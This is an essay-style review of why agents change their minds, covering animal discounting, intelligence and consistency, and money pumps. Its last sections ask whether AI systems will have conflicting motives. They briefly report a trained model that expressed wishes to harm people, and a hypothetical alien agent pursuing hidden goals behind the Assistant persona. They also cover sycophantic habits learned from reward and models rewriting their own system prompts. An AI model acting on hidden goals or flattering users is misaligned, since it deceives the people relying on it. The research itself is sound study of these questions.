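In that stable environment, conflict between the advisers is mostly a side effect of damage, and it rarely changes what an animal does. Conflict becomes useful when the environment changes in ways that animals can't detect. Animals with differing advisers then behave differently from one another, and some will suit the new conditions. This benefits the population, but it doesn't explain why one person would plan on Monday to refuse cake and then eat it on Friday. The result also depends on assuming that damage to one module doesn't spread to the others.

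### Genes from two parents

In Livnat and Pippenger's model, inner conflict arises even though selection acts only on the whole animal. The evolutionary biologist David Haig has proposed that some inner conflict comes from selection acting differently on genes within the same body.

When a mother's children all have different fathers, a gene that a child inherits from her has a 1 in 2 chance of also being in the next child, while a gene from the father has almost none. Suppose a more demanding child gains 1 unit of benefit and its younger half-sibling loses c units. A gene from the mother that causes such demands spreads only if c is below 2, but one from the father spreads however large c is. This difference matters only for genes whose effects depend on which parent they came from. Some mammalian genes work this way, including about a hundred known in humans, and biologists call this genomic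 imprinting.

Children with Prader–Willi syndrome lack working copies of certain genes that are normally active only when they come from the father. As babies they suckle weakly, as Haig's theory predicts. Later they develop an enormous appetite, which the theory can explain only by also assuming that a child who eats other food demands less milk from its mother.

Experiments on mice bear more directly on self-control. Claire Dent, Anthony Isles and colleagues found that mice without the mother's copy of a gene called *Nesp55* chose small, immediate rewards more often than normal mice. In 2018 they reported the opposite effect in mice without the father's copy of another gene, *Grb10*. The results show that imprinted genes can increase or reduce impatience. They don't show that a conflict between parental genes is the reason, since two genes are a small sample and *Grb10* also affects growth.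 Haig's theory is also about conflict between a person and their relatives, which differs from taking something now and being worse off later oneself.

### How long animals wait

If these pressures have shaped patience, species with different ways of life should differ in how long they will wait. Jeffrey Stevens, Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered several primate species a choice between two pieces of food now and six later, and lengthened the delay until the animals were indifferent. If an animal discounts hyperbolically, food loses two thirds of its value over that delay and half its value over half that delay.

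| Species | Delay at which they were indifferent | Time for food to lose half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | About 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Common marmoset | About 14 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Bonobo | About 74 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Chimpanzee | About 123 seconds | 61 seconds |

Tamarins and marmosets are closely related monkeys of similar size. Marmosets eat a lot of tree gum, which they get by gnawing a hole and waiting for the gum to flow, while tamarins hunt more insects. The difference in patience fits this difference in diet, but the species differ in many other ways, and comparing one pair can't show which difference matters. In a 2014 comparison of 13 primate species, Stevens found that larger animals waited longer, possibly because small animals use relatively more energy while they wait. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss waiting costs as a separate reason for discounting,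 and point out that such costs would explain why animals discount large rewards less steeply than small ones.

Some birds can wait much longer than the few seconds that pigeons typically manage in choice experiments. In a 2013 study, Goffin's cockatoos held a nut in their beaks for up to 80 seconds without eating it, to trade it for a better one. But the cockatoos were waiting for better food rather than more food, and they already had a nut to hold, so the two tasks may not measure the same ability.

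People look far more patient than any of these animals when they choose between sums of money months apart. But they usually make such choices once, from a written description, and have often eaten recently. Animals are usually hungry, learn the delays through many trials, and get food each time. When Rosati and colleagues gave people and chimpanzees a similar choice, with food and a two-minute delay, the chimpanzees waited in about 7 choices out of 10 and the people in about 2. The people could buy a snack afterwards, so this doesn't show that chimpanzees are more patient. Koji Jimura and colleagues found in 2009 that thirsty adults discounted sips of juice noticeably over delays of less than a minute. The usual claim that humans are uniquely patient rests largely on comparing money with food.

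These experiments mostly measure how steeply animals discount, and provide little evidence on whether they change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin could name only pigeons, starlings and people as well-studied examples of inconsistency.

### Data that could decide

An experiment could distinguish Sozou's explanation from Dasgupta and Maskin's. Researchers could raise some animals on food that sometimes vanishes during a delay and others on food that sometimes arrives early, then test both groups with fixed delays and a chance to switch. If early arrival causes changes of mind, only the second group should switch to the smaller reward. The experiment would show only what animals can learn in a lifetime. To learn about selection, researchers would need to compare species, using records of how food ripens and disappears in the wild.

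| Explanation | Data that could test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown risk of loss | How often each species' food vanishes in the wild, and how steeply the species discounts | Species that face high risks are no less patient |
| Uncertain arrival time | How often each species' food comes early | Species whose food is never early change their minds just as often |
| Foraging rule | The same rewards offered as a choice, and as a decision to stay or leave | Animals choose no more profitably when deciding whether to stay |
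| Cravings that correct errors | How well people judge food in sight and food they must go and get | Their judgments are equally reliable in both cases |
| Limited brain size | Simulated brains that evolve under limits on their size | The best small ones rarely contain opposing parts |
| Genes from two parents | Effects of imprinted genes on impatience in species with one mate for life | The effects are as strong as in species with many mates |

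The foraging rule has come closest to being confirmed, in tests on blue jays. Human plans that fail over weeks or months are much harder to compare with animal behavior, because no other animal has been shown to make such plans in a form that researchers can measure.

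## Whether intelligence or reflection makes people more consistent

Intelligence or enough thought may help people keep to their plans, but much of the evidence that people cite for this is about patience. An impatient person can still keep to every plan, so a test score could predict how long people will wait without predicting whether they change their minds.

### Test scores and patience

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discounted delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of 0.23. With a correlation of that size, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also be the more patient about 57 times in 100. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, report correlations between 0.17 and 0.31 from later studies with larger samples.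 These correlations are small, but personality predicts discounting even less well. In one sample of 1,252 people, the impulsive traits that had any link with discounting correlated with it at about 0.10.

For *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2009), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues interviewed a random sample of about 1,000 German adults at home. Participants chose between money now and more money a year later, and took two short tests from a standard IQ battery. Those with lower scores were more impatient, even after the researchers allowed for schooling, income and difficulty in borrowing. For the Global Preference Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues asked 80,000 people in 76 countries to make similar hypothetical choices. In most countries, people who rated themselves as better at mathematics were more patient. Self-ratings are a crude measure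 of ability, so the survey is better evidence that the pattern is widespread than of how strong it is.

Income could produce this pattern by itself. Someone with no savings has good reason to take 100 dollars today, and growing up poor can also lower test scores. Controlling for income helps with this, but it also removes part of the effect of intelligence if intelligence helps people earn more and earning more allows them to wait.

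Studies of older people are useful here because their schooling ended long ago. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* found that, among about 385 people, those with lower cognitive scores discounted future rewards more steeply, after adjusting for education and income. *Cognitive Decline Is Associated with Risk Aversion and Temporal Discounting* found steeper discounting among people whose scores had dropped faster in earlier years. Poor health might still cause both the decline and the impatience.

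Careless answering can also look like impatience. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, gave Chilean high school students six choices between 500 pesos and a sum one week later that rose from 450 to 950 pesos down the list. A perfectly patient student takes the 500 in the first row and waits in the other five. If such a student picked at random a fifth of the time, they would get each row wrong one time in ten and give a perfectly patient set of answers only 53 per cent of the time. Most of their mistakes would make them look impatient.

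In research on risk, this problem seems to explain the whole effect. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found no credible link between ability and risk aversion once it allowed for questionnaires that make mistakes look like caution. But the Chilean students made few obvious mistakes. In the first study, 87 of the 92 switched at most once from taking the earlier sum to waiting as the later sum rose, and in the second only 3 of the 81 chose 450 pesos in a week over 500 now. Across both studies, students who scored one standard deviation higher in maths were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose the patient option every time, compared with an average of 25 per cent.

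### Waiting for a second marshmallow

The best-known evidence on ability and patience comes from Walter Mischel's work with preschool children at Stanford. An adult left a child of about four alone with a treat and promised a second one if the child waited. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer tended to score higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for maths, but they came from only 35 children, most of whom had well-educated parents.

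Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan published a much larger test in 2018, using data on about 900 American children and focusing on those whose mothers had not finished college. Waiting time at four still predicted school achievement at 15, but the correlation was half the size of the original. It shrank by another two thirds when they controlled for family background, the home and the child's early ability. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't.

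Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed the same children to age 26 and reported in 2024 that waiting time did not reliably predict how they were doing as adults. In 2020, Daniel Benjamin, Mischel and others had found that the waiting times of 113 of the original Stanford children did not predict their wealth or other measures of success in their forties.

These studies weaken the claim that a patient four-year-old will do well in life. They weaken the evidence linking patience to ability much less, because early ability helped explain the outcomes the test had seemed to predict.

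A child may also eat the marshmallow because they reasonably doubt that the adult will bring a second one. In a 2013 experiment, Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin had an adult promise 28 children better art supplies. Half of the children got them, and half got an apology. The children whose adult had kept the promise then waited 12 minutes on average for a second marshmallow, and the others waited 3. So a child who gives up after three minutes may have changed their mind about waiting, or may have stopped expecting a second marshmallow.

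### Teaching children to wait

Keidel and colleagues cite twin studies that attribute about half of the variation in discounting to genes, but a partly inherited trait can still respond to teaching. Sule Alan and Seda Ertac randomly assigned a course on imagining one's future self and thinking ahead, which trained teachers gave to children of eight and nine in Turkish primary schools. In a 2018 article they reported that children who took the course made more patient choices when real rewards were at stake, and still did so almost three years later. These children were also less likely to get a low mark for behaviour, and the effect on patience appeared again in a second sample. Some of them may have learned what answer adults hoped for, though the better behaviour marks suggest that they learned more than that.

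Teaching might also make people more consistent by helping them understand the choices they face. In a German trial, Melanie Lührmann, Marta Serra-Garcia and Joachim Winter randomly assigned high school students to a short course in personal finance. The students who took it made fewer time-inconsistent choices, responded more sensibly to interest rates, and more often put all their money on one date instead of splitting it. The researchers concluded that the course had improved the students' understanding of the choices without changing how much they cared about the future.

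### Present bias and ability

If intelligence works by restraining impulses, it should matter more for choices between now and later than for choices between two later dates. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with their second group of 81 students, who chose between payments now and next week, and also between payments in four and five weeks. Students with maths scores one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to give a perfectly patient set of answers for the earlier pair of dates, and 6 points more likely for the later pair. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also found no significant link between maths scores and the number of present-biased choices.

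Students in this experiment who took the 500 pesos "right now" did not collect them until lunchtime the next day. In a β–δ model where the present lasts a day, β would therefore have no effect on the choice.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked some younger students to answer the same questions again and write down a reason for each choice. The 20 students in this comparison made an average of 4.25 patient choices out of six the first time and 5.05 the second. All of them gave reasons on the second attempt, so practice may explain part of the change. Making students remember a seven-digit number had no clear effect on their patience, but it may have been too mild a distraction, since it didn't consistently hurt their maths either.

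Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, estimated β and δ separately for 1,066 people training as truck drivers in the United States. Both were higher in people with higher IQ, by similar amounts. They point out that this counts against the view that intelligence mainly controls impulses, because β should then have risen more than δ. They propose that people perceive the value of a distant payment less clearly than that of cash in hand, especially if they have lower IQ scores, and that people avoid options they can't perceive clearly. Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were also about 15 percentage points more likely than those in the bottom quarter to answer the questions about delay without contradicting themselves.

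Other studies find that present bias has little to do with ability. *Which preferences associate with school performance?* reports that among university students, present bias had a correlation of −0.05 with the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.01 with a test of knowledge. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of a few short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates* reports that in a representative survey of Hungarian adults, patience was linked most strongly to education, wealth and financial decisions, while present bias was linked to saving and money troubles.

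Researchers would probably measure a weak link even if the true one were stronger. Comparing a person's answers about now and later, as measures of present bias do, cancels out much of what is stable about the person but keeps the errors in both answers. Among the university students, the two answers correlated at 0.62. Keidel and colleagues report that measures of the same person's discounting on different occasions correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8. If we take 0.70, the usual formula for the reliability of a difference gives

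(0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21,

where 1 would mean a measure with no error. A true correlation of 0.30 between ability and present bias would then appear as about 0.14, and researchers would need about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The Chilean comparison had 81.

The sample of truck drivers was large enough, but they answered everything in one session, and Halevy's experiment showed that a single session is a poor predictor of who will later change their mind. A study would settle the question if it gave several hundred people an ability test, asked for their plans, and asked again on the planned date.

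### Twenty-five budgets

Economists can also test whether one utility function could explain a person's choices without assuming anything about what the person wants. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this with more than 1,000 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). In each of 25 rounds, a person divided tokens between a red and a blue account, knowing that only one, chosen with equal probability, would pay out. The cost of a token in each account changed from round to round.

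Suppose in one round someone can have up to 100 red tokens, up to 50 blue ones, or any mix on the straight line between, and takes 20 red and 40 blue. In another round the limits are 50 red and 100 blue, and they take 40 red and 20 blue. In each round they could have bought the mix from the other round and had a fifth of their budget left over. No utility function that always ranks more tokens above fewer can explain both choices.

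The score measures how much a person wastes through such contradictions, and a score of 1 means perfect consistency. In this example, each budget would have to be a fifth smaller to remove the contradiction, so the person scores 0.80. The Dutch participants averaged 0.88.

Choi and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education scored higher for consistency, as did men and younger people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar income, education and family structure. Consistent people may manage money better, but managing money may also improve people's scores.

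Two studies used tests of this kind to see whether education itself makes people more consistent, and their results differed. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2018) studied a programme in Malawi that gave randomly chosen girls a year of financial support for secondary school. Four years later, these girls made more consistent choices than those who had not received the support. James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce (2019) compared English people born just before and just after the cut-off date for a law that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. The extra year raised people's qualifications and incomes but had no effect on the quality of their decisions. Perhaps schooling matters more where pupils would otherwise get much less of it.

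A hyperbolic discounter could score a perfect 1 on this test because all 25 choices concern the same moment. A person with one utility function today and a different one next week would pass both times.

### Keeping or correcting an answer

A more direct way to study reflection is to show people that their choices break a rule and see whether they mind. The classic case is a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the table shows what each option pays, in millions.

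| Ticket | First choice: A | First choice: B | Second choice: C | Second choice: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they like a sure million, and D over C because the chances are nearly the same and the prize is larger. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A matches C and B matches D. According to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory, chose A and D when he first saw the problem, but after thinking it over he decided that he had made a mistake.

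In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom and let them choose again. Most who had violated it did so again. In an earlier study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, business executives were more willing to accept the axiom, but they had discussed their choices with the experimenter and may have been deferring to him.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid that pressure by having people choose their own rules. Participants read six axioms as abstract rules and, with money at stake, picked the ones they wanted their decisions to follow. They then made lottery choices that could break those rules. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, they could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both alone. Many changed their choices.

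Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six control rules, to catch people who would accept any rule put in front of them. Sixty per cent of participants picked all six axioms and 64.5 per cent picked none of the control rules, but only 39 per cent did both. People who scored higher for understanding were more likely to pick the independence axiom and less likely to pick its control version. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no clear difference to either choice.

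*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk (2026)* objects that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching". Stating a rule in the abstract makes it look attractive, much as showing people a photograph of the cake instead of the cake itself made it easier for them to choose the fruit. Slovic and Tversky gave arguments on both sides, which may be why fewer of their students changed their choices.

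People who truly accept the axioms may still not become consistent over time. These experiments concern risk, and participants revise their answers calmly, with nothing tempting in front of them. Ben, who ate the cake while thinking he shouldn't, would probably have picked the rule "do what you planned" and revised any answer that broke it, but his difficulty came on Friday, when the cake was in front of him.

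### A money pump for someone who changes their mind

Some theorists expect inconsistency to correct itself because it costs people money. They usually argue from the money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays at each step and ends up with what they started with. Wentworth's committee avoids such trades.

A dealer can construct such a series from the running example. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 per day owns a claim to 5 units on day 7. On day 0 the dealer offers to exchange it for 12 units on day 9, for a fee of 0.5. The person values the 12 units at 1.20 and the 5 units at 0.63, a difference larger than the fee, so they accept. On day 7 the dealer offers the 5 units back for a fee of 0.9. The person now values the 12 units, still two days away, at 4, and the trade gives them 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 immediately, so they accept again. They end up with the original 5 units, having paid 1.4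 in fees. The dealer can repeat this every week with a new pair of rewards.

On day 0, a sophisticated person foresees that they will pay to swap back on day 7. Accepting the first offer therefore means paying 0.5 now to end up with 4.1 units on day 7, which are worth 4.1/8, or 0.51, today. Refusing leaves them with the full 5 units, worth 0.63 today, so they refuse. If the dealer makes the exchange final, they accept and pay the fee.

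| | Naive person | Sophisticated person, exchange reversible | Sophisticated person, exchange final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Pays 0.5 to exchange | Refuses | Pays 0.5 to exchange |
| Day 7 | Pays 0.9 and takes the 5 | Takes the 5 | Waits |
| Day 9 | Nothing | Nothing | Receives the 12 |
| Total received, minus fees | 3.6 | 5 | 11.5 |

Foresight stops the money pump without removing the inconsistency. In the middle column, the person loses nothing to the dealer but gets 5 units when they could have had 12. Because no one is profiting from the mistake, the person has no series of losing trades through which to notice it.

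The dealer also must have no competitors. If the rewards can be sold, someone else will give nearly 12 units on day 7 for a claim to 12 units two days later, so the impatient person can have almost all of it immediately. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv have argued more generally that competition among traders protects people with inconsistent preferences from money pumps. But most failures of self-control concern goods that nobody can sell, such as next week's sleep or a clear head tomorrow morning, and a person can lose these repeatedly without a dealer.

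Experience may correct people's forecasts more than their preferences. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) asked customers of an American payday lender, which makes small, expensive, short-term loans, how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated it, while the rest were right on average. Customers would also pay a good deal for an incentive to stay out of debt, which suggests that they saw themselves as inconsistent. They had apparently become more sophisticated and kept borrowing. (The comparison is between different customers, so people who had always expected to borrow again may simply have stayed with the lender longer.)

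It is also unclear whether inconsistency usually does people much harm. A 2016 literature review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found little evidence that people who violate rules of consistency are worse off for it. In the Dutch data, more consistent people did tend to be wealthier, but this is only a correlation. If the losses from inconsistency are mostly small or hard to notice, a person's subagents also have little incentive to make the deals that Wentworth and Lorell argue would unite them under one utility function.

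### Ranking sixty minds

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, hypothesised that more intelligent entities are less coherent, and tested this against people's judgments. Four volunteers listed 60 entities in four categories: machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of "a single fixed utility function". He did not tell the volunteers his hypothesis. Within each category, entities with higher average rankings for intelligence tended to have lower average rankings for coherence.

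Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The 14 volunteers all knew him, and all had or were working towards doctorates. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. People may also see incoherence where they fail to understand a plan. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

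The tests on people mostly found the opposite, that those with higher IQs or more education contradicted themselves less. But the comparison is loose, because the truck drivers and the Dutch participants made a few dozen similar choices about money, whereas Sohl-Dickstein's volunteers judged everything an entity does, and a sea anemone has few ways to contradict itself.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a less coherent agent can also be more effective. For example, a hypothetical agent with 10 units of ability that puts 80 per cent towards one goal applies 8 units, while an agent with 100 units that puts only 30 per cent towards it applies 30. In a reply titled *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub judged the survey and the arguments around it too weak to support their conclusions, and thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

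Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the judgments with measurements, such as the share of an animal's time or food that goes to things unrelated to survival and reproduction. Three years later, he and his co-authors measured AI models instead in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026).

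## Whether divided humans imply divided AI: the arguments

One argument for expecting conflicting motives in AI systems starts from people and needs no tests on the systems themselves. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Humans are the best-studied agents with general intelligence.
- Humans are divided.
- The causes of their division also act on AI systems during training.
- Capable AI systems will therefore probably be divided too.

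### What the human case can show

Humans are the best-studied generally intelligent agents, but they are close to a single example. Everyone alive shares the same ancestry and the same kind of brain, so studying more people does not show how a different design would behave. Language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, are a special case because they learn from human writing. That writing includes a great deal about broken resolutions, so they might inherit human inconsistency directly.

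Calling humans divided can mean that their preferences are inconsistent, or that each person contains lasting parts with their own goals. The evidence for inconsistency is fairly good, though the effect is modest. The evidence for lasting parts is much weaker, since single-agent models can explain most of the same choices and brain scans mostly point to a single value signal. An argument about AI is therefore stronger if it starts from inconsistency.

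Some of the proposed causes have no counterpart in AI. A network doesn't get hungry, and it has no genes from two parents with different interests. The limit on brain size carries over, because every network is finite. The best-developed case for a shared cause comes from a theory about learning rather than evolution.

### Many habits from one reward

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the shard theory of human values. *Shard theory is it true for humans* summarises their example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to work out where it might be. Each reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, making the baby more likely to think that way in similar situations. The baby ends up with a collection of habits triggered by different situations, and Pope and Turner think adult values are made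 of such habits, which they call shards.

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which also strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so the same might happen in AI. If developers reward a programming assistant when its code passes tests and when users like its answers, it might learn to check its work, agree with the user and finish quickly. All three habits earn reward during training, but they conflict when a user insists on a mistake. The assistant could learn these habits without having reward itself as a goal.

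*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the theory to reinforcement learners in general, including humans. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, described shard theory as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. Under that comparison, it matters less that AI systems did not evolve.

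Critics of shard theory object that genes explain part of the variation in many human traits, including about half of the variation in discounting. Pope and Turner allow for genes, but only as a crude source of rewards that experience then builds on. If the critics are right, shard theory describes people badly, though it could still describe AI systems, which have no genes. The theory is also so vague that almost any behaviour could fit it, because its proponents haven't specified which groups of neurons make up a shard or when two habits count as one.

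In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a network that gives the theory some support. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. But the network was small and its task was simple. One reader of *Shard theory is it true for humans* suggests in a comment that the theory suits very basic learners, while larger ones that run for longer might develop higher-level goals.

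### One objective and one set of weights

The main objection to the analogy is that AI training is more unified than human development. Training adjusts one set of weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, to improve one score. If two habits conflict in a way that lowers the score, training changes one or both of them. No group of weights can gain by leaving more copies of itself, as an imprinted gene can.

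The usual reply is that one objective does not guarantee one learned goal. Natural selection favoured animals only for leaving descendants, yet it produced animals that want food, sex and warmth. The maze network had one objective but learned to pursue two things, because the training mazes never made it choose between them. Training also resolves only the conflicts that arise during training. Language models have more than one objective anyway, since developers first train them to predict text and then reward them for helpful and harmless answers.

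This reply makes several learned goals plausible, but it gives no reason to expect present bias. Reinforcement learning normally uses a constant discount rate, which keeps plans consistent and helps guarantee that learning converges. Researchers who want a present-biased system have to build one, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) did in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* with an agent that acts by hyperbolic discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares time-consistent and time-inconsistent hyperbolic agents on Atari video games, and reports that accounting for changes in the best policy over time is critical to learning well.

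Limited foresight can still make an AI system inconsistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that values the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything after them. It can take a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step the agent plans to collect at the next one, but when it gets there it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever and receives nothing. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have this design, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward players in this way.

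The third premise is therefore partly right. Learning from rewards could give an AI system several goals that conflict in new situations, but the system would lack most of the proposed causes of human impatience.

### Many characters in one model

Language models might be divided for another reason, which applies only to them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to imitate many people and fictional characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of these personas, called the Assistant. On this view, users talk to the Assistant much as readers follow a character in a novel. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. The training is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would do both.

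An agent isn't divided just because it has many characters available. A novelist who can write both a miser and a spendthrift need not be torn between saving and spending. For the analogy with people to hold, several characters would have to influence the same decision or take turns during one task. The characters may also be less separate than they seem. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a role played by a model keeps a core of features associated with the Assistant, while characters in a written story lack that core.

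Whether a model is divided also depends on what counts as the agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the view that a model behaves too differently across contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to describe it. They think a persona, or the model as it runs in a single conversation, is a better candidate for a mind. The model is divided almost by definition if it counts as the agent, but one persona in one conversation might be more consistent than most people.

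The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation contains a lasting agent. A model produces text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and he argues that little except the transcript connects one step to the next. That resembles Strotz's infinity of individuals, with a new one for each token. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward a great deal of internal information. By their count, Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier tokens when it predicts what follows the 101st token.

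Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals, and describe several possibilities.

| View | What is behind the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | Yes |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays in character |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character appears | Not entirely |
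| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No |

The actor and the shoggoth are the closest to a second self. Marks and colleagues see some evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because models given text that isn't a conversation usually continue it, as they did before the later training. They also expect that much more of this later training would give goals outside any character more opportunity to develop.

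### Agents made of agents

Theories of committees, including Ngo's, describe what the parts of a mind might agree on. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a more general theory of agents made of agents, such as companies made of departments. He counts something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behavior, and he is interested in cases where this is true of both the whole and its parts. In his picture of AI training, a system comes to contain "smaller AIs", perhaps one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. These interact, the whole system changes, and it might even prepare data for its own further training.

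Kulveit has no formal theory yet. He wants one that represents parts and wholes as the same kind of object and can describe a whole that gains power at its parts' expense. One reviewer of his essay was not fully convinced that the hierarchical frame matters, and suggested that it might be possible to treat humans as single agents. The reviewer also gave a simple case in which two players can't be treated as a single agent. Each player tosses a coin instead of choosing heads or tails. Each may have a good reason, such as a belief that the other would exploit any definite choice. But no goal for the pair would make two coin tosses strictly better than every definite pair of choices, so the pair has no goal of its own.

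Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formal account of when subagents gain by combining. They treat each subagent as a set of probabilities for what the network will do, and say that a subagent gains when the combined network tends to do what that subagent finds likely. To combine two equal subagents, they multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

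Suppose one subagent gives three possible answers probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and the other gives them 90, 2 and 8. Together they give 91.8, 4.1 and 4.1. Each subagent's score is the logarithm of its own probability for the answer given. Both average scores rise from −0.375 to −0.360, because the combination favours the answer both consider most likely. With only two possible answers, both scores can't rise. If one subagent gives the first answer 90 per cent and the other gives it 60, the combination gives it about 79, which raises the second subagent's average score and lowers the first's.

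Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents that disagree can never both gain when there are only two outcomes, but that whole groups can gain when there are three or more outcomes. If the network averages the subagents' probabilities, no group can benefit without a loss to some member. These results show which coalitions could be stable, but not that a trained network contains any. A set of probabilities is also a very minimal kind of agent.

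### An agent that rewrites its own preferences

Even if training produces a divided system, it might not stay divided. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) argues that a hyperbolic discounter that could modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time.

In the running example, the chooser plans on day 0 to wait for the 12 units due on day 9, but takes the 5 units when day 7 comes. On day 0 it gives day 7 a weight of 1/8 and day 9 a weight of 1/10. Suppose it can rewrite itself on day 0 so that each date permanently keeps its weight. On day 7 it then still values the rewards at 0.63 and 1.20, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that always keeps its first day's weights is time-consistent in every environment.

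The rewriting favours whichever self does it. In the table, the same choice is assumed to come up again a week later, with 5 units on day 14 and 12 on day 16.

| When the agent rewrites itself | Choice on day 7 | Choice on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Takes the 5 (5.00 against 4.00) | Takes the 5 (5.00 against 4.00) |
| Day 0 | Waits (0.63 against 1.20) | Waits (0.33 against 0.71) |
| Day 7 | Takes the 5 (5.00 against 4.00) | Waits (0.63 against 1.20) |

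If the agent rewrites itself on day 0, the self that would have existed on day 7 loses the 5 units it wanted. If the agent waits until day 7, that self eats the 5 units and makes every later self patient. An agent that waits is like a smoker who plans to quit after the weekend and then does so.

The rewritten agent also becomes more patient with age. On day 0 it would wait at most one day for a reward twice as large. On day 99 it would wait up to 100 days, because the weight it gives rewards takes that long to halve, from 1/100 to 1/200. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* notes that freezing the weights can almost destroy one source of reward, while balancing them makes that source far more important in the long run.

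Self-modification doesn't necessarily make an agent patient. abramdemski suggests that present selves could accept the preferences of later ones and live for the moment, and that outside factors determine which stable arrangement an agent reaches. A naive agent has no reason to modify itself, since it already expects to wait. A system made of context-triggered habits has no single discount curve to preserve, so the outcome might depend on which habits were active when it modified itself.

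Published experiments on self-modification in 2026 are a long way from this. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models repeatedly edit their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, while their weights stayed the same. Over 54 runs, two Claude models always chose to stop editing eventually, while GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11 per cent of its runs. One GPT-4o run continued to 101 rounds after the experimenters extended the limit. Stated values such as honesty survived the editing in all six models. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models would act, and a model may stop editing because of its training, not because it has resolved a conflict.

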